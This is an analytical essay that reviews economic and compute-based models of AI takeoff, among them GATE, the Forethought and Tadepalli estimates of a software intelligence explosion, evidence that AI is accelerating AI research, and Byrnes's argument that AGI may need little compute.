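Epoch AI's *GATE* replaces that assumption with a calculation. A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who controls the world economy, chooses investments to maximize people's consumption over time, giving later consumption less weight. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides the available compute between training AI and running it.

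The link from compute to automation is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₁) / (log C₂ − log C₁)

Here f is the share of tasks AI can do, f₀ is today's share, and C is the effective compute used to train the most capable model. f stays at f₀ until C reaches C₁, and AI can do every task once C reaches C₂. Running a model for longer can partly make up for a smaller training run. By default, using 100 times as much inference compute has the same effect as using ten times as much training compute, within limits.

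AI workers then join human ones in producing output:

Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35

K is capital, L combines the work that people and AI do on every task, and A is technology outside AI. Because A never improves, growth is slower and comes entirely from accumulating AI workers and capital.

The tasks within L are complements, so the "weak links" left to people limit output. But the limit is loose under GATE's default values. With capital fixed and an unlimited number of AI workers for the tasks AI can do, output could rise to at most 1/(1 − f)^1.65 times its original level if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. If they couldn't move, the limit would be 1/(1 − f).

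| Share of tasks automated | Highest output if workers move | Highest output if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 3.1 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 45 times | 10 times |

An economy that automated half its tasks and reached the higher limit in five years would grow 26% a year. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, write in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that they were surprised by how little automation fast growth required. In the default simulation, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50% to 70%. They then made the simulation more pessimistic by simultaneously lowering the perceived returns to research, making investors unsure how far automation could go, and preventing workers from changing tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

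These results make the middle position look plausible, because growth speeds up well before AI can do every task. But they depend on AI automating a third or half of all tasks, and the simulation calculates that share from compute alone.

### Why the simulated investment is so much larger than the real one

In its announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI reported that investment in the supply of compute might exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time. Potlogea and Ho put the planner's optimal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world GDP. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital spending of the five largest US technology companies that year at $380 billion, less than a sixtieth of that amount, even though the figure includes spending on things other than AI.

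The $25 trillion figure is based on global wages. Workers earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide, and AI able to do all work would produce at least as much. If spending $25 trillion brings full automation forward by six months, it roughly pays for itself, even without counting the growth that follows.

Epoch AI does not treat the figure as a forecast. When it announced GATE, it called an immediate shift of 20% of world output into AI unrealistic, and said the model produced this result partly because it assumes AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. Potlogea and Ho thought the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 was extremely unlikely. They couldn't say which factor missing from the model mattered most for investment, but still took the result as some evidence that the world was investing too little.

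Adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly, are one possible explanation for the gap. Chip factories take about two years to build, and their suppliers can't expand overnight either, so a sudden rush of orders pushes up prices. GATE already includes such costs, and they are steep. By default, the average price of new compute relative to its normal price is

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

where x is the amount bought in a year as a share of the existing stock. Suppose the existing stock is worth $500 billion at normal prices. Spending another $500 billion would increase it by about 37%. Spending $25 trillion, 50 times as much, would increase it by about 174%. The planner would be paying 50 times as much for less than five times as many new chips, and still thinks it worthwhile.

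Real adjustment costs could be even steeper at such speeds, since nobody has tried to spend a quarter of world output on chips. At the speeds seen so far, they have been milder than this formula implies. In GATE, doubling the stock in a year would raise the average price tenfold, while tight supply in early 2026 raised chip rents by about 30%. Adjustment costs therefore probably explain only part of the gap. They do affect proposition (b), because they keep extra money from reliably buying more compute. If AI budgets multiplied overnight, most of the extra money would go into higher prices until new factories opened.

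Uncertainty probably explains more of the gap between modelled and actual investment, although the way GATE represents it doesn't reduce investment enough to close the gap. Potlogea and Ho modelled investors facing a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. Combined with lower perceived returns to research, this cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, or $16 trillion. Lower perceived returns alone made little difference.

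Both changes leave the planner in a much better position than a real investor. Even in the bad case, AI takes over nearly a third of the world's work, which could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. Reducing the returns to research doesn't reduce the returns to buying chips. The planner still includes AI's benefits to everyone, while a company receives only what its customers pay after competition has driven prices down.

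These differences add up quickly. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will do all the world's work, and expects investors to keep 10% of the $50 trillion in that case. The expected income is then $500 billion a year, which would justify spending closer to actual investment than to the planner's. Either percentage could be wrong by a factor of several, so the gap doesn't prove that investors are making a mistake.

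Real companies also borrow money and can go bankrupt. Wachter and Wachter take this into account and infer companies' expectations from their spending. US technology companies' capital spending was on course to roughly double in 2026, and the five largest firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter find that the investment planned through 2027 is consistent with an AI boom that raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. That is a big bet, but it implies much less confidence than GATE's default simulation, in which the planner treats full automation as certain.

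The planner invests first, while AI is still producing little, which is the reverse of the order in proposition (a). Private investors have good reason to be slower, because they learn from revenue whether AI is as useful as they hoped, and revenue makes it easier to borrow. So growth may still help AGI development by making people more willing to fund it, even if the world could already afford to.

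### Growth after AGI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy that already has AGI. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that every kind of work, including physical work done through machines, takes a finite amount of compute, and that the world's compute grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Growth can't continue for ever without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food. Supplementary work, which might include crafts or hospitality, can stay the same size while the rest of the economy expands. Compute eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, since a fixed number of people would otherwise hold everything back. Total output then approaches

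Y = A × (Q + H) + N

Q is the total amount of compute. H is the human labour that competes with AI, measured by the compute that would replace it. N is the value of the supplementary work that only people still do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. The equation adds the contributions of people and compute. Before AGI, these contributions multiply each other, so a shortage of either limits output.

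H and N stay bounded while Q keeps growing, so output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. Suppose human labour is worth 100 units of compute, and the economy starts with 10 units of actual compute, which doubles every year. Let N be zero and A be 1. Output rises from 110 to 120 in the first year, or 9%. Its growth rate reaches 76% a year after five years and 99% after ten. Over those ten years, labour's share of income falls from 91% to 1%. Wages don't fall in this example, but nearly all the new income goes to the owners of compute.

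The delay could be long. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 FLOP per second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP per second, or 80,000 times existing computing capacity. If AI needed as many operations as a brain to do the same work, and compute doubled every year, compute would take 16 years to match people's contribution to output. More efficient AI would shorten the delay.

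Restrepo also lets AGI do scientific research, and the pace of technological progress then depends on how fast compute grows. Economic growth can continue even with a shrinking population, but it never becomes infinite. The model doesn't produce an accelerating loop, mainly because it takes the growth of compute as given and doesn't let richer economies buy more of it.

In this economy, rapid growth results from AGI, and the equation doesn't explain how anyone pays to develop it. Output becomes proportional to compute after AGI, but that doesn't establish that compute produced AGI.

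### What the models take for granted

These models support proposition (a) less than their discussion of feedback might suggest. In Cotra's forecast, transformative AI arrives with the economy growing 3% a year, and in Restrepo's model the economic boom follows AGI. Davidson's model and GATE support a weaker claim, that AI's contribution to the economy before AGI helps fund further progress. But automated research matters more than a bigger economy in Davidson's model, and in GATE the spending comes before the growth.

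All four fit proposition (b) much better, largely because their builders assumed it. Epoch AI's guide to Biological Anchors describes the framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that better software only lowers that amount. Epoch AI's documentation for GATE limits the model's use to a world in which AI improves only through more compute and better algorithms. Restrepo assumes both AGI and abundant compute. When a simulation of this kind shows AI advancing as compute grows, the result reflects an assumption built into it.

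Scaling laws and the past growth of compute support this choice, but it leaves out some of the things most likely to prove it wrong. Davidson and GATE leave out data, which Erdil and his colleagues regard as one of the main shortages. A single measure of effective compute also doesn't distinguish algorithms that do an old task with less compute from those that make a new task possible. *GATE* lists both problems among its limitations, and adds that delays in moving data between chips could severely restrict training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP, however much was spent on chips.

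Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, thought it modeled how money from automation pays for chip factories better than earlier work did. But he couldn't tell how it handled some of the most important questions about takeoff, including how the returns to software research fall as software nears its limits. Potlogea and Ho say that in GATE a software intelligence explosion would require the whole economy to grow by more than 1,000% a year. The model therefore can't represent a scenario in which AI improves rapidly on existing chips while the economy grows at its usual rate.

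In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay, Scott Alexander compares Cotra's and Davidson's older forecasts with figures that John Crox assembled from Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson came close on how fast spending would grow and how fast compute would get cheaper, but they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year rather than about 30%. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they expected. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

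By this measure the framework did well, because progress continued to track effective compute. But the forecasters badly misjudged how fast algorithms would improve, though they were nearly right about what money would buy. This is a problem for proposition (b) unless the better algorithms resulted mostly from more compute.

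## The view that automated AI research can advance without growth

If better algorithms matter this much, AI that could find them would speed up its own development. This is the main argument against proposition (a). In this argument, AI companies would automate AI research first, and the resulting software intelligence explosion would take AI past human level while the rest of the economy changed little. Davidson has developed the argument since 2023 with colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects something similar.

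There are practical reasons to expect AI research to be automated before other work. AI researchers work on computers and can often test an idea by running code. AI companies understand this work better than any other, and they can use a new model for it without waiting for customers to adopt it. The sums are also small relative to the world economy. Anthropic's nearly $40 billion a year for compute is under 0.04% of world output.

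### The feedback loop and the returns to research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson start from AI that can replace every remote research worker at a leading AI company. They call it ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). A company with ASARA could run far more AI researchers on its chips than it has human researchers. The AI researchers would find better training methods, network designs and data. Better software would let the same chips run more researchers, or more capable ones, who would find further improvements.

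Diminishing returns work against the loop, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. A standard equation from growth theory includes both forces:

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software and L is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

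Once AI does the research, L rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, which is the same as the returns to research, r = λ/β, being greater than 1. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If r is above 1, doubling that input more than doubles the AI workforce, which then completes the next doubling in less time.

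If λ = 1 and r = 2, β is 0.5, and each doubling of software takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.5 instead, β is 2, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | First five doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2 years | 3.1 years |
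| 1 | 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 15.5 years | 512 years |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would take only 20.5 months. Software can't improve forever, so the equation must stop applying at some point. In the bottom row, progress never quite stops, but it soon becomes too slow to matter. Values of r just above 1 give a fairly gentle acceleration, which matters because most estimates of r are close to 1.

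### Forethought's estimates

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson found that the compute needed to train a language model of a given ability had halved about every eight months, and the cost of running one about every four months, though part of the fall in running costs came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They used a halving time of six months for both. Since the research workforce had probably taken longer than that to double, they concluded that r was probably above 1.

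Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that there is about a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate. In its simulation, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and never gets more chips. Research labour rises 900-fold, but software progress speeds up only 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, because experiments still need compute and researchers working in parallel duplicate some effort.

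| Progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| More than 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of total progress, and Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of it. Three years of total progress from software alone would therefore take six years' worth of software research. At the median speed-up, a company would do eight years' worth in one year if the pace held steady. So the 60% figure depends mostly on the initial jump in pace, and on progress not slowing too soon afterwards. Getting ten years of total progress in one year would usually require the pace to rise further after that jump.

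In the simulation, acceleration doesn't last long when r starts at its median value, because r falls steadily as software approaches its physical limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that those limits are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 10 orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings, r drops below 1 after six doublings.

The eightfold jump is therefore one of the most important numbers in the model, and the evidence for it is thin. That evidence includes a survey of five researchers, whose guesses about the overall speed-up ranged from twofold to twentyfold. Davidson and Houlden say the distance to the limits is also guesswork, and write that "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They expect that a real company would keep buying chips, which would make progress faster than in the simulation. But they also assume that labour can partly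 replace compute in experiments, which other researchers dispute.

The argument also depends on someone having already paid to develop ASARA. Davidson and Houlden estimate the room for improvement from a system trained with 10^28 FLOP. At 2023 hardware prices, about $5 billion of chips running constantly at full speed could perform that many operations in a year. That sum is well within private budgets. If the first such system needed a thousand times as much compute, the chips would cost about $5 trillion, and (a) would look much more plausible.

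### Cheaper AI labour and a wider range of tasks

Forethought's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, thinks this is implausible. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

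*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute can do on tasks that AI already performs. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. If chips and human staff are fixed, a software intelligence explosion requires both kinds of progress to have returns above 1, and a surplus in one can't make up for a shortage in the other.

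Suppose efficiency improves without limit but capability doesn't. AI labour becomes almost free, and the tasks left to people hold research back. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, total research output can't exceed its human-only level multiplied by

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from GATE. With half the tasks automated, research could then rise at most about sixfold, and with 90% automated, about 370-fold. If tasks couldn't substitute for each other at all, the limits would be 2 and 10.

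With the same chips, only better efficiency can enlarge the AI workforce. If a company has 1,000 researchers and its chips can do the work of another 1,000, teaching the AI more kinds of task spreads those chips over more work, but the company never gets more than 2,000 researchers' worth.

Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff at leading laboratories. In continuous growth rates, this is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. The result is within the range of other published estimates of returns to software research, which have central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

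The estimate for capability is 3.45. It uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still left to people, and counts only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from software. The distribution of task lengths comes from 96 tasks in METR's tests, which may include fewer very long projects than real research does. If so, 3.45 is too high.

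When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, which is a clearer result. Explosions occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Existing estimates of efficiency progress range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, and the lowest leaves out gains that depend on larger training runs.

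The model covers less than Forethought's in some ways. It leaves out the compute used for experiments, and AI never takes over all of the research. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient, although forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect such judgement to matter a great deal.

### How much AI already speeds up research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Some of the new code was also for tools and fixes that nobody would otherwise have made.

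A newer measure covers research as well as coding. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sorts the company's model development into 378 kinds of task, weights them by staff time, and uses the company's own models to rate how far AI has automated each. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That is a fast change in who does the work, but the measure doesn't cover how quickly the work gets done or how much it improves the next model.

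A rough calculation shows why AI progress may speed up much less than code output does. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, their code output rises eightfold, and they do everything else at the old pace. If the two halves of the job count equally and each partly limits the other, a researcher's output rises by √8, or 2.8 times. If labour and experiment compute also count equally, software progress speeds up by √2.8, or 1.7 times. Software supplies only about half of all progress, so if compute grows as before, AI improves about 1.3 times as fast.

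Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of the overall pace of progress to the research labour it would require. Software progress would have to run two to three times as fast, which takes roughly four to nine times as much labour. Because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, Cotra guesses that Anthropic would need about ten times as much by now. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Greenblatt had guessed a lower requirement of about five times in Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

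The best evidence that progress has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

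The main public measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80% figure.

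Another possible explanation for the speed-up is that Anthropic benefited from a new training method later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI found that the best AI models began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers started training models to reason at length by trial and error. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models drove that change and that Anthropic's showed no similar speed-up until late 2025. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, but its argument that AI is the main cause now is among the redacted material. Outsiders therefore have better evidence for the speed-up than for its cause.

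### Forecasts after METR's assessment

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. That increase is about 80% of the 90% rise METR measured (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

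All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. By their definition, this AI is so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work, which is roughly AGI, will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

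Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in several ways. They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement, late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on automated work, and mid-2028 by extending its staff's reports of their own speed-up. Among the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. These methods all draw on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data came from several.

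Estimates had also been changing quickly. In spring 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers' productivity had risen about 1.6-fold, enough to speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved.

As AI takes over more research tasks, progress can accelerate for a while whatever the value of r, so a speed-up today doesn't show that r is above 1. r determines what happens once there are no more tasks to take over. For this reason, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly toward an earlier date for fully automated AI research but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion afterwards. He thinks METR's result shows that better models add much more research labour than he expected. The result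 is weaker evidence of how much progress that labour will produce if compute stays fixed, and he still considers an explosion far from inevitable.

### Whether research is easier to automate than other remote work

Someone might object that AI research is as hard to automate as any other remote job. Researchers choose problems, judge doubtful results and abandon projects that aren't working. AI that could do this could presumably also manage a company's accounts or run a marketing campaign. If so, AI could transform the economy as soon as it could replace AI researchers.

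Progress on research tasks has been very uneven, which supports part of the objection. Anthropic gives each new model code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another test, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance lost through weak supervision, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

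There is less evidence on judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked its models for a better next step. The best model's suggestion beat the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, 64% doesn't mean the model had better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic says large gaps remain in choosing goals.

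Still, research can speed up before it is fully automated. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that people could set directions while AI did the rest. Under Tadepalli's formula, automating 90% of tasks puts the upper limit on research output at 10 to 370 times the human-only level, depending on how well the automated tasks can compensate for the others.

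Even if AI learned to do research and every other remote job in the same month, it could affect AI development first. A developer could use it on its own chips almost immediately, while most employers would have to reorganise their work, check its reliability and find enough computing power, so the economy might take years to change. Therefore (a) holds only if AI needs something from the wider economy before it can do the research. The most likely candidate is the experience of ordinary workplaces that Erdil and his colleagues think today's models lack.

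## The view that a better algorithm could need little compute

Forethought and the AI Futures Project expect automated research to begin with language models that took enormous amounts of compute to train. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain for clues about future AI, argues that today's models need so much compute because they use the wrong kind of learning algorithm. He expects AGI to come from a different kind, which he thinks could run on one gaming graphics card. If he is right, proposition (b) is true of language models but not of AI in general.

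### The brain as a working example

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units with much the same layered structure, which start with almost no knowledge and learn everything from vision to engineering. The genome that specifies the brain is small, and evolution had little time to add complicated machinery between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet.

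In Byrnes's account, language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which gives them a fast start but ties them to what people already know. Children can develop language without imitating it. Deaf children in Nicaragua, for example, created a grammatical sign language without having learned one from anybody. He says a language model trained on no grammatical language would never produce any.

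The brain also seems to learn with little computation. If it performs 10^15 FLOP per second, the figure Erdil uses, then thirty years of life come to

10^15 FLOP per second × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, mostly in 2022. That is twenty times the estimated 10^24 FLOP in thirty years of a brain's computation. One modern datacentre chip performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so 360 of them at full speed could do those thirty years of computation in a month. A commenter on Byrnes's essay put the 2025 cost of 3 × 10^23 FLOP at about $200,000. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would cost about $700,000.

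For years, developers have therefore used more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime, but they have not produced AGI. Either a much better algorithm exists, or the comparison with the brain leaves out something important.

### How uncertain the brain figure is

Neurons don't do arithmetic, so nobody can count a brain's FLOP directly. In a report that Byrnes discusses in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Joe Carlsmith multiplies the number of signals crossing synapses, the connections between neurons, by the FLOP needed to reproduce each signal's effect. With 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

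Byrnes prefers 10^14, and considers even that a cautious upper bound. He argues that reproducing every neuron would be wasteful if programmers understood what the neurons were computing together. He compares this to software that imitates the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990. One programmer's exact imitation struggled to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, but less exact ones ran the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

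Other estimates are much higher. Restrepo's range for the brain goes up to 10^18 FLOP per second, and the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that AGI would need 3 × 10^17 five years after its first demonstration. The table shows how much the results depend on which estimate is used.

| Brain's speed in FLOP per second | FLOP in thirty years | Compared with GPT-4's training | Chips to do it in one month | Cost at 2025 prices |
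|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 1/200 | 36 | $70,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 1/20 | 360 | $700,000 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 times | 36,000 | $70 million |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | 50 times | 360,000 | $700 million |

A small team could afford only the upper rows, but a large AI company could afford any of them. So the uncertainty matters a great deal for Byrnes's idea of a small project and much less for proposition (a), provided somebody already has the algorithm.

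Counting operations may also overstate what the chips can do. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that the chips reach their advertised speeds only when multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers, while activity in the brain is sparse. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the brain's efficiency, thinks training an AGI would take around 1,000 graphics chips, mainly because of the memory it would need.

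Byrnes originally replied that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which a gaming card could read through 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the figure to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised 9,000 books. That is more than a gaming card can hold, but Byrnes still saw a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from 2023 could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. Even if Cannell is right, a well-funded start-up could afford 1,000 chips.

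An AGI that takes little compute to run could still take a lot to train. Byrnes quotes Holden Karnofsky's estimate that training one of today's models takes several hundred million times as much compute as using it for a year. For a person, the ratio is about 20, because becoming a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of engineering. If AGI's ratio is like a person's, almost anyone who can run an AGI can also train one.

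### Yudkowsky on insight and hardware

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long expected a small group to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. His claims about hardware go further than Byrnes's. In a discussion with researcher Richard Ngo, which Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence on a 286, a chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually run AGI on a home computer from 1995.

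Byrnes knew of no written justification for either claim, and he doubts the one about the 286, which can address only 16 megabytes of memory. Yudkowsky was talking about how little hardware would be enough after a very long search for better methods. He guessed that people might need a hundred or a thousand years to get close to AGI on the 1995 computer. Even if he is right, compute could still decide who gets to AGI first in the next decade.

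Yudkowsky also argued, in Byrnes's summary of his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, that human brains and institutions are so inefficient that AI would soon be much better at AI research and rapidly improve itself. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* objects that arguments for sudden jumps leave out the physics of computation and the engineering limits it imposes. Byrnes expects a sudden jump even without self-improvement. He thinks that AI good enough to do excellent AI research could already learn almost anything else, so the decisive step would have come before that point.

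### What follows if a small project could succeed

Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI will need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. He expects researchers to use something like ten datacentre chips, which at full speed would finish such a run in a little over three weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train AGI. Chip export controls would restrain few of them, and he thinks governments would gain only a little from knowing where all the giant data centres are.

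Investment and economic growth would also be poor guides to when AGI will arrive. Developers in the models of Davidson and Epoch AI need ever more money for chips, but a team that needs only ten chips would have little reason to sell an early version, so its work might not show up in revenue or GDP. Byrnes expects superintelligence within two years of the first results that look relevant to AGI, after 0 to 30 person-years of research, while *AI 2027* has millions of person-years over a similar range. Before those first results, the decisive work could be little-read papers about toy models. Byrnes guesses that the new algorithm will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", but says nobody really knows.

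Compute would regain some importance after such an algorithm was discovered. More chips could run more copies of the AGI, or larger and faster versions, so the companies with the biggest data centres could gain the most even if someone else had found the algorithm.

### Whether the first version would need a large cluster

An algorithm that needs little compute could still take a lot of compute to develop. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt argues that researchers will first have weaker, less efficient versions of the algorithm, which will become useful when somebody runs them on a very large cluster. He expects a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Early versions might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts. On the 10^15 estimate, one run would take 10^27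 FLOP and cost roughly $700 million at 2025 prices. Large AI companies could afford this, but most start-ups and university groups couldn't.

Greenblatt also doubts that AI would pass through the human range as quickly as Byrnes expects. Byrnes compares the AI he predicts to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself board games without human examples and soon surpassed every human player. From the published training curves for Go, Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more compute. He expects AGI to need even more, since he thinks each tenfold increase will bring a smaller gain.

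Byrnes replies that the transition would be gradual only if a specific bottleneck kept early versions below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, even though they could already do impressive work. He can't think of one. Once researchers understand the brain's method in outline, he says, some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them fill in the details. He also thinks a start-up or university group could find a much more efficient algorithm, and would try it on the chips they already had before anyone built a giant cluster to run it.

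Byrnes also draws support from the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in 2026, he argues that researchers usually get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow fairly soon after finding a new approach, though he calls the analogy weak evidence. Another weakness is that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM was much smaller in small runs, so a good new algorithm might look ordinary in a test on ten chips. Byrnes expects the new algorithm to need so little compute that researchers could test it quickly and often, but this assumes the low compute needs that Greenblatt doubts.

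### Evolution's contribution

A lifetime of learning starts from a brain that evolution has already designed. Counting only the compute used in a lifetime could be like counting the compute used to train a model and leaving out all the research that produced its code. If people had to repeat evolution's search, the compute in the table would be a tiny part of the total.

Byrnes thinks evolution supplied some useful settings and structure, but no more than a small team could work out by trial and error. The size of the genome partly supports him, since it limits how much design evolution could have stored. But even a design small enough to fit in the genome could be hard to find, just as a short computer program can take a long time to discover.

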